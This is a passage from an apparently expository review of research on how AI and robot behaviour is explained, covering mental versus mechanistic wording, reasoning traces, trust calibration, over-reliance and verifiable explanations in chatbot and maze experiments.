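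People also say they find this kind of explanation useful. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck gave 468 people in the UK a list of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding the action, from 1 to 7. Each type of explanation appeared seven times, so its total score could range from 7 to 49.

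| Type of explanation | Median total | Average per item |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and goal together | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief alone | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal alone | 36 | 5.1 |
| The action restated | 20 | 2.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between belief and goal explanations. Explanations combining the two came out best or joint best for 64 per cent of participants. This fits Malle's theory, in which an intention requires both a belief and a desire, but the combined version may also have done better because it contained more information. Restating the action adds no information, so it is a very weak baseline, and the experiment included no mechanistic explanations for comparison.

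The belief explanations were also plainer than the label suggests. The one for a robot that had prepared a meal was "It was close to a usual mealtime," a fact that a sensor log could also contain. Participants were rating the relevance of the robot's information, and the study offers no evidence that they would have preferred the sentence with "I believed that" in front of it.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had ordinary people write explanations, including mechanistic ones. They showed 54 people short traffic animations from a set of 14, in which a blue car might wait for pedestrians or brake when a ball rolled into the road. For each animation, the writers answered several prompts, including why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (teleological), how the situation had influenced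 it (mechanistic), and what changes would make it act differently (counterfactual). Another 382 people then rated 986 of the answers on how satisfying, complete and detailed they were.

Raters preferred answers to the teleological prompt over answers to the counterfactual one, but answers to the mechanistic prompt did just as well (the advantages were 0.09 and 0.10). For a car that turned right and stopped at a crossing, one writer said it acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, which earned an average of 4.8 out of 5. Another wrote that the pedestrians had influenced it to slow down and stop, which earned 4.78. Of the rated answers, 73 per cent mixed at least two types of explanation.

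The main evidence for purpose comes from a different analysis, in which raters also scored how much each answer dealt with the car's "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)". This score predicted perceived quality better than any other feature, including how much the answer mentioned other road users or the road layout, and the effect held for answers to all three prompts. However, the same people gave both scores, so someone who liked an answer may have rated its other qualities generously too. The researchers had also told the writers, but not the raters, where the car was going, so an answer that mentioned the destination gave the raters new information. Finally, the question combined goals with desires and intentions, so the scores can't be used to separate teleological explanations from mentalistic ones.

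Half the writers were told that the blue car was self-driving, and half were told only that it was a car. Their answers received similar ratings for quality and purpose, which suggests that people describe both kinds of vehicle similarly. But the rating questions always called it a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether people would accept the same explanation more readily from a human driver.

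Values can serve as reasons too. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) programmed a simulated shopping robot with two rules: leave the shop with as many of the items as possible, and never leave with anything it has not bought. The robot can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch. No number of extra items can outweigh the rule against stealing, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If someone asks why it didn't take everything, the program works out a course of action in which the robot does, identifies the rule this would break, and compares the two outcomes. It then answers that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

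This explanation includes the kind of contrast case that Jacovi and colleagues ask for, and it draws on the same rules that determined the action. In a test with 89 people, it scored higher than two alternatives on the statement "I understand how the robot makes decisions". One alternative gave the underlying logic almost word for word, and the other said only that "The alternative would have broken more important rules." Participants also trusted the robot's ability to obey norms more with the full explanation than with the logical one, but the difference between the full explanation and the vague one was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A robot that only mentions important rules may therefore gain much of the same trust as one that identifies them.

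### Whether reasons help people predict

None of these four studies had participants predict what a machine would do next. Kopecka and Such asked people which explanations they expected, and note that people might not prefer those explanations or find them the most useful. Kopecka and colleagues measured perceived usefulness. Kasenberg and colleagues asked people whether they understood the robot, but did not check whether they did. Gyevnar and colleagues came closest, because for their trust item they asked raters whether an explanation helped them tell when to trust the car and when not to. But this item measured only raters' opinions, and the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored barely higher on it than the counterfactual one.

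Yet prediction is a large part of the case for this view. Knowing the porter's reasons helps the supervisor because she can anticipate what he will do. Jacovi and colleagues also treat a wrong prediction as a clear sign that the user's mental model contradicts the system. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) distinguishes whether the intentional stance is useful for predicting robots from whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, and which mental states people attribute to them. In 2019 there was already plenty of evidence that people take the stance, but the stance's predictive value remained "largely unassessed".

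The explanations people like best aren't always the ones that most help them predict a system, as the search-and-rescue study by Zhang and colleagues found. The type of explanation people rate highest can also depend on the system. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Celar and Byrne, in which counterfactual explanations were more satisfying than mechanistic ones and more helpful for prediction. Celar and Byrne's program judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit and gave counterfactual explanations such as "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit". This explanation mentions no belief or goal, but it nearly reveals the program's rule. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people want explanations that give purposes only when a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. This is plausible, but their study compared ratings, so it can't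 show that explaining the car's purposes would also have helped people predict its behaviour.

Thellman and Ziemke propose borrowing a test from child psychology, the false-belief task. A participant watches an agent see where an object is, then watches the object move while the agent is away. The participant must predict where the agent will look for it. To answer correctly, the participant has to reason from the agent's false belief, whereas knowing the object's location would be enough if the belief were true.

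A similar test could use the hospital robot. A cleaner moves the charger from ward 3 to ward 5 overnight, but the robot's map does not update. Nurses who saw the move have to predict where the robot will go when its battery runs low. Some have heard "I believe the charger is in ward 3", others have read "stored charger position: ward 3", and the rest know only that the robot's goal is to charge. If the first two groups both predict more accurately than the third, information about the robot's belief has helped. If the first group also predicts more accurately than the second, the mental wording has helped too, because both groups had the same information.

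## The case that mental language overstates what a system can do

A nurse who hears a robot say "I believe the charger is in ward 3" may correctly predict where it will go next but overestimate what it can do. People who believe something can usually explain why, and they change their minds when a colleague corrects them. If she expects the same of the robot, she may mention to it in passing that the charger is now in ward 5 and assume that it has updated its map. If its software can't do this from speech, the robot will still drive to ward 3.

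Critics of mental language worry about errors like hers. They argue that a mental word leads to a mistake in four steps, and each step is an empirical claim that could be false.

| Step | In the hospital | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A mental verb suggests a mental state | The nurse takes "I believe" to mean that the robot has a belief | Does mental wording make people see a mind? |
| The listener infers other capacities that usually go with that state | She assumes that the robot can take correction | Do people also credit the system with awareness or understanding that nobody mentioned? |
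| The listener expects competence that the system lacks | She thinks it now knows about ward 5 | Does seeing a mind make people trust the system more? |
| The listener relies on the system wrongly or blames the wrong party | She sends it on a long delivery, and when it runs flat she blames the robot instead of its developers | Do people follow wrong answers more often, or blame the system in place of its makers? |

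The argument can fail at any step. The nurse might see a mind in the robot and trust it less for that reason, or trust it more and still check the map. The argument also assumes that the robot lacks the capacities the words suggest. Whether it does depends on how the robot works and on whether mental terms can be literally true of a machine.

Some critics would rule out many everyday ways of describing AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that an AI system makes mistakes or answers questions, because such wording can hide how far the system differs from human cognition. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, similarly argues that a purchasing specification requiring a system to "see an apple" is less useful to a regulator than one that sets the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerance for error. On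 blame, Brookings points out that people and institutions choose a system's objectives and decide where to use it.

### Mental verbs in research papers

Specialists use mental language too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experts who do so can beg the question, because their words imply the understanding or agency that is in dispute.

In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) looked for mental language in 3,533 papers on explainable AI, from a collection that ends in April 2020. They listed 30 terms for AI systems, such as "model", "algorithm" and "network", and kept the 12,893 sentences in which one of these was the grammatical subject. They expected sentences of this kind, such as "the model thinks", to be the clearest cases.

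A search for a fixed list of mental words would miss any that were not on the list, and would confuse different senses of the same word. "Make" is physical in "make a salad" but mental in "make a guess". The researchers instead used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to represent each occurrence of a term as a list of numbers that reflects the sentence around it. Similar uses of "model" get similar numbers, so a clustering program could group them. It produced 835 clusters. The researchers set aside clusters that were small or came from a single paper or author, which left 205, and examined 46 of these by hand. They picked the largest clusters and those with the highest and lowest scores on two existing measures of mental language. They found three types of mind attribution:

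- Metaphorical attribution (199 sentences) uses verbs such as "learn" and "predict", which have settled technical meanings. A model that "predicts" computes an output from an input.
- Attribution of awareness (73 sentences) uses verbs such as "consider", "take into account" and "focus on". These have no agreed technical meaning, and convey only that something influenced the model.
- Attribution of agency (85 sentences) describes the model as making decisions. These clusters had the most uses of "why" and "because", which suggests that researchers turn to this language when they explain what a system did.

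The counts don't measure how common mental language is, because the researchers read only a fraction of the clusters and chose many of them for their extreme scores. The papers also predate ChatGPT. Someone can write "the model considers" without thinking that the model has a mind, so Hindennach and colleagues separate mind attribution, which is a matter of wording, from mind perception. They ran an experiment to test whether one affects the other.

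Their metaphorical type also supports a reply to the critics that some mental verbs are dead metaphors. Few programmers think of a person remembering when they talk about a computer's memory, and the same may be true of "learn" and "predict". In the corpus, a sentence in which a model "predicted" a label fell into the same cluster as one in which a model "processes" an image. Journalists may use such verbs similarly. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University found, in a study covered by News From The States, that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the technology was like a person.

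The reply works well for "learn" but less well for "consider" and "decide", which have no technical meaning. A metaphor that researchers no longer notice can still suggest human thought to a nurse who has never trained a model.

### Calling a model's intermediate text "thinking"

Researchers often call a language model's reasoning trace its "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to both names and prefer "intermediate tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time). In the 2026 version, they argue that the usual names are wishful, have little evidence behind them, give users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work.

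The argument begins with how models learn to write the intermediate text that comes before an answer. During training, a program checks the model's final answer and adjusts the model so that correct answers become more likely. Typically nothing checks the intermediate text, so it only has to help the model reach the right answer, and it could do that without meaning what it appears to mean.

This is hard to test on a large general-purpose model, which may write pages of text about an easy problem. The group therefore trained models on a narrow task, finding paths through mazes, and described the results in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Each training example had a maze, a correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A* follows exact rules, so a program could check whether the intermediate text that a trained model wrote was a valid search leading to its answer.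 Kambhampati and colleagues draw on three results:

- Valid intermediate text and a correct path went together only loosely, especially in mazes unlike those in the training data.
- Models trained with the search record of a different maze did about as well as models trained with the right one, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two.
- A model trained on complex mazes often failed on an open grid with no walls, and in many cases wrote until it ran out of room. The length of the text was therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem.

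They suggest that intermediate text works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model learns to produce some text A such that

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone).

Nothing in this inequality requires A to make sense to a person.

The maze results show that intermediate text can improve answers without being a meaningful account of how the model reached them. They don't show that a general-purpose model's text is meaningless, since such a model, unlike the maze models, has learned from a great deal of human reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues don't claim that it is meaningless either. They argue that any sense a reader finds in the text may be a coincidence, so users should not judge an answer by it. They exempt the commands that a model sends to other software, because that software must be able to interpret them.

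Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing about the "aha" moment. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, highlighted places where its intermediate text contained "aha", as though it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati's group replies that a person's "aha" marks a change of internal state, whereas the model has no such state and its next step differs only by one more word in its input. But some computation inside the model made "aha" likely at that point, and it might have registered an error or a new approach. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

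Mental language can affect engineering as well as users. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) identifies five human-based assumptions in LLM research methods, including that models must reason in natural language. DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and the company retrained it to write more readably. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the model's answers became less accurate, and nobody measured any improvement in the validity of the text. The researchers propose letting models use whatever intermediate text works best and having users or independent programs check the answers.

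### The dispute over reasons

"Reason" is another word that might overstate what a system can do. Defenders of reason explanations say that people need them to use AI advice responsibly. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who has good but not conclusive grounds for shortlisting an applicant, April. The company's software ranks her too low for the shortlist. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether the software has picked up something he missed or has marked April down because she is a Black woman. They argue that he could not properly bear responsibility for following the software or overruling it, because either choice would be arbitrary. If he knew the software's reasons, he could compare them with his own.

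Baum and colleagues think that reasons make it possible to hold Herbert responsible, whereas the critics fear that treating software as an agent lets people escape responsibility. Baum and colleagues use a deliberately modest definition, in which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output, and the system need not be aware of it. They accept that a neural network may have no decision process in the relevant sense, or one too complicated for people to grasp. In such cases they would explain a simpler surrogate model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

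Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion from Dennett's intentional stance. His example is a neural network that uses 80 pieces of information to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its "beliefs" would include the facts of the case and the generalisations learned in training. One might be that prisoners over 21 are high-risk if their offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knew a few such rules could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7 would get a low risk score. Like Dennett in 1971, Zerilli doesn't claim that the system literally has beliefs.

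He also argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are short and still support predictions. If a council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded most members than from scans of the members' brains during the vote. A full technical account of a neural network would likewise make it hard for a prisoner to find what they need to know. Critics who want plainer wording have to show that it can be as brief and as useful for prediction.

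But in Zerilli's parole example, the listener makes the prediction from the rule. An explanation that called it a rule instead of a belief would be just as short and lead to the same prediction. Mental wording is more plausibly useful for a system that pursues a goal in varied ways, like the porter who looks for another route when the basement is locked. Zerilli concedes that the parole network's "desire" to assign a risk score may seem too trivial to count as a desire.

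Graff thinks even the modest use of "reason" is a mistake. On causal or dispositional theories, having a reason involves taking something to count in favour of an action, and it is unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to that. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation presents a decision favourably from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation should then be able to say accurately why a consideration counted in favour of the decision, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. If an explanation method finds that April's postcode lowered her ranking, it has identified a cause, but not a concern or belief that would explain why the postcode counted against her. Graff would call this a causal explanation, and warns that calling it a reason risks creating false expectations and possibly over-reliance.

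Part of this dispute is about the word "reason". Baum and colleagues could accept "her postcode lowered her ranking" as a reason in their functional sense, and Graff could accept it as a cause. Herbert would learn the same fact either way. The remaining question is whether calling it a reason would lead him to expect something more.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who give reasons for their decisions often then regulate their own behaviour to fit those reasons. Someone who says he rejected an applicant for lack of management experience will feel some pressure to apply the same standard to the next one. AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation, so a listener used to human reasons may expect a consistency that nothing in the software provides.

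### An early test of wording and trust

By 2024 many people had warned that human-like descriptions would make people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and 16 imaginary products, arranged in eight pairs. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. A restaurant app, for example, either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Participants always compared one product in human-like wording with a different product in plain wording. They said which they would trust more for their own use, which they thought would give users better output, or both.

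When choosing what they would use themselves, people picked the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions (51 per cent), which is not significantly different from an even split. The result was almost the same when they chose which would produce better output.

People did prefer human-like descriptions of some products. In the first of two studies, the descriptions of recommendation apps and personal assistants used verbs of thinking, such as "understands" and "remembers", and people chose these descriptions 56.5 per cent of the time when asked which product they would use themselves. The second study used the same kind of verbs for tutoring and shopping apps, and the figure fell to 49.8 per cent. It described recommendation apps and assistants with verbs of agency instead, and people still chose the human-like descriptions 55 per cent of the time. The type of product therefore seems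 to have mattered more than the type of verb. For a courtroom program called Judy, people preferred the description that did not mention a "brain" and "digital neurons".

These results are evidence against the claim that any human-like wording raises trust. They are weaker evidence about explanations, because nobody used a product or read its explanation of a decision. People who distrusted both products still had to choose one, and many wrote that they had picked the lesser evil. Each plain description removed only one type of human-like language, and any other types that remained may have made the differences smaller. The survey also measured trust, whereas Bender and Inie later objected that human-like wording hides a system's limitations, which a reader could misunderstand without trusting the product more.

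The plain descriptions also caused misunderstandings. One participant thought a legal program would be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the researchers had only replaced the term "neural networks" with "weighted networks". Another read that an email assistant ran on "automatic pattern matching" and trusted it with personal data "more than any AI", without realising it was an AI.

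## The case that users need explanations they can check

Saying that an email assistant uses "automatic pattern matching" doesn't tell users how often it makes mistakes, and neither does saying that it "understands". Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as autopilots and alarms, care more about this missing information than about the choice between mental and mechanical words. They want users to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, so they judge an explanation by whether it helps users catch errors without making them reject correct answers.

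### Trusting automation too much or too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate part of a job without considering how well people can do the rest.

False alarms are a common reason people stop relying on automated systems, and they often arise because designers forget how rare the emergency is. Suppose a ward robot checks 1,000 times whether a frail patient is standing alone, and the answer is yes 10 times. If the robot catches all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other checks, about 50 of its 60 alerts will be false. A nurse who ignores every alert will be right about five times out of six, but she needs a way to tell which alerts are real.

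In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that an explanation can prevent distrust of a good system. Students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they knew why the aid might err. Because this kind of explanation describes the aid in general, it gives less help in deciding whether the aid is wrong about a particular slide. It might also lead people to excuse a bad aid's errors.

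Lee and See give real cases of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that people fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to understand fully, and that appropriate trust requires information about what the machine does (its performance), how it works (its process) and why it was built (its purpose). The dispute over mental language is mostly about process and purpose, and an operator can understand both without knowing how often the machine fails.

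### Explanations that only raise agreement

Several earlier studies found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that these gains appeared only where the AI system alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the people working with the system. If a system is right on 90 questions out of 100 and people are right on 70, even a nonsensical explanation will raise their score to 90 if it persuades them to agree with the system every time.

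One study used a system about as accurate as its participants. The tasks included judging whether a text was positive and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. People working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

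If explanations raise agreement whether or not they are correct, perhaps their content hardly matters. The classic evidence for this is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked each of 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

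| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the reason given in the middle request adds no information. Psychologists call such a reason placebic. For small favours it worked as well as a real reason, but for large ones it had no effect, a result that popular accounts often leave out.

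The evidence for even the first half is weak. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A partial replication by Folkes in 1985 did not reproduce the result.

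In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third saw real ones that described the calculation and how certain the system was. The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

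The groups were tiny, and the empty text also promised "the best result" to users who took the recommendation, which may be why four of them overruled the mother's taste. Meaningless explanations can also backfire. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. In both experiments, explanations changed people's opinion of a system without showing them whether its answers were right.

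### Checking the answer instead of judging the reasons

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, working out whether a maze has a way through may take a long search, but if the system highlights a route, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions seem hard to find but are quick to check.

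The same style of explanation can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the user only has to read that sentence to check the answer. If a system classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the user has to read the whole review to find out that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

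Those highlights may be faithful, in that the praise did influence the system. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, though it may help people learn over time what a system is good at. Exposing a bad reason also doesn't show whether the answer is right. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor must examine the scan from scratch.

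With cheap enough checking, even a poor system is useful. In one of their examples, Avery classifies images correctly 80 per cent of the time and the AI system only 10 per cent of the time. If Avery can always tell when the system is right, and otherwise does the task alone, the expected accuracy is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82,

which is better than either could do alone.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew each study's result. An experiment that varies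 how easy the explanations are to check is a better test.

### What checking costs

One of those five results comes from such a set of experiments, reported by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The paper treats over-reliance as a choice between accepting the system's answer, which takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake, and solving the problem or checking the explanation, which takes effort but catches errors. People should check when the benefit outweighs the effort. If a system is wrong on one maze in five and each correct answer pays 50 cents, catching every error is worth an average of 10 cents a maze. If a correct answer pays one cent, catching every error is worth only a fifth of a cent a maze, and few people would trace a long path for that.

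Five experiments with 731 people tested this. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked one, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Whenever it was wrong, the path it gave as its explanation went through a wall.

- Without explanations, people followed wrong answers more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no clear difference on either, but it reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 by 50).
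- Written directions ("left, left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. On medium and large mazes, they led to more over-reliance than highlights did.
- When the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid 50 cents instead of one cent.
- In a series of choices about pay, people gave up more money for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for highlights than for written directions.

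The written directions contained the same path as the highlights, so the information alone was not enough. This is a difficulty for language models, which mostly explain in prose that readers must match against a map, a document or a piece of code. The results also help explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people could easily judge the tone of a text without help, and that the written explanations of the logic questions were too hard to follow.

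The maze tasks favour explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A language model can support a wrong answer with an argument that has no apparent error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such perfect explanations, and that people may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions in a chatbot's answers

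Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the explanations that chatbots give by default, which are paragraphs of facts supporting the answer. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In 9 of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it. Nine of the 16 took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

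In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question first and was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, so they could add or remove an explanation and three links to sources.

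| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Had a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. When explanations came without sources, people rated the justification about equally for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask anything further.

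Yet explanations raised the number of correct answers overall, because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by fewer than 5. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 63 to 72 per cent. Bansal and colleagues warned about this kind of gain, since someone who agreed with everything would score 90 per cent. On the same assumption, people would be more accurate with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the system were right less than about 57 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people behave the same way with a more accurate model.

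Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what human-factors researchers want from an explanation. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

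Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it didn't. With only three such questions, something else about them could explain part of the gap. Still, most people accepted these answers, even though they could have refuted each one from the text on the screen.

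In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a later experiment on fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI system more used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Those who trusted the system more were also more likely to follow its advice, so the people most exposed to its errors tended to use the evidence least.

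*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, examines whether explainability and trust go together, and notes that explanations raise trust in some contexts but not in others. In the human-factors view, even a firm answer would not show whether explanations help users, because trust can rise without becoming better calibrated.

### Answers that nobody can check

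Fok and Weld raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Suppose the ward robot warns that a patient is at high risk of falling this week. The nurse can check the facts behind the warning, such as the patient's medicines and last two falls, but not the warning itself. Even a week without a fall wouldn't show that the warning was unreasonable. Predictions about whether a prisoner will reoffend have the same problem. Questions of taste or moral judgment may have no demonstrably correct answer.

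In other tasks, an answer can be checked in principle, but the user lacks the knowledge or information to check it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a test of counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single one. When people could see all the information about a case, these explanations made them rely on the AI system more than no explanation did. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

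Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether each answer turned out to be right. Two loan applicants might have identical records and receive the same prediction, yet one repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, a bank clerk who follows both predictions relies on the system appropriately for one applicant and inappropriately for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the user could have expected the system to do better than the user would alone. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

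By that standard, a user who can't check an answer needs the system's track record more than its reasons. If the nurse knows that 30 per cent of patients with a high-risk warning have fallen within the week, she can decide how much time to spend on the next warning. But she can't tell from that figure which patients the robot is wrong about, and if she always defers to whichever of them has the better record, the two together can never be more accurate than the better one alone.

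## Does mental wording make people see a mind and blame it?

Critics of mental language expect that a nurse who hears a robot say "I believe I have enough charge" will see a mind in it, and will blame it instead of its developers if its battery runs out. Researchers can test both expectations by describing the same machine or event to different people in different words, then asking them what the machine is capable of and who is responsible for the outcome.

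### How researchers measure mind perception

Researchers usually measure how much of a mind people see in a system by asking them to rate it on a list of mental capacities. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The average rating depends a good deal on which capacities are listed. For example, one of the 40 was "doing computations", and someone can give a language model the highest rating for that without seeing any mind in it.

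Studies of robots and chatbots often use five scales from the Godspeed questionnaire instead. They run from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent, and the five answers add up to a score of at most 25. Only the unconscious-to-conscious scale is directly about having a mind, so a rise in the total could just mean that people found the system more competent.

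Marchesi and colleagues built the InStance test to find out how people explain a robot's behaviour. Each of its 34 items has three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, doing something such as grasping an object or pointing. Below them is a slider with a mechanistic sentence at one end and a mentalistic sentence at the other, and the person moves it towards the description that seems more plausible. For example, an item might show iCub turning its head towards a cup, with one sentence attributing the movement to the calibration of its neck motors and the other to curiosity about the cup. The slider starts in the middle, and the further someone moves it towards the mentalistic sentence, the more they have taken the intentional stance on that item.

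Writing sentences that were clearly mechanistic or clearly mentalistic proved difficult. Before the main study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without the photographs and with "Agent A" in place of the robot's name. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the researchers revised 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that point. In the finished test, people leaned towards the mechanistic sentences but still chose a substantial number of mentalistic ones. Someone who prefers "curiosity" to "calibration" for a given set of photographs may not think iCub is curious, since the calibration sentence may just fit the pictures badly.

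The same difficulty affects direct questions about intention. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 university students pictures of "Ellis" in a kitchen, with Ellis as a person for some students and a humanoid robot for the others. The two groups gave very similar ratings of how intentional Ellis's behaviour was. But both groups had already read captions saying that Ellis "lies about having cooked the dinner" and "is frustrated over cooking", and people can follow a story in those terms without believing it. As Thellman and colleagues point out, cartoon viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks, though they don't think he exists.

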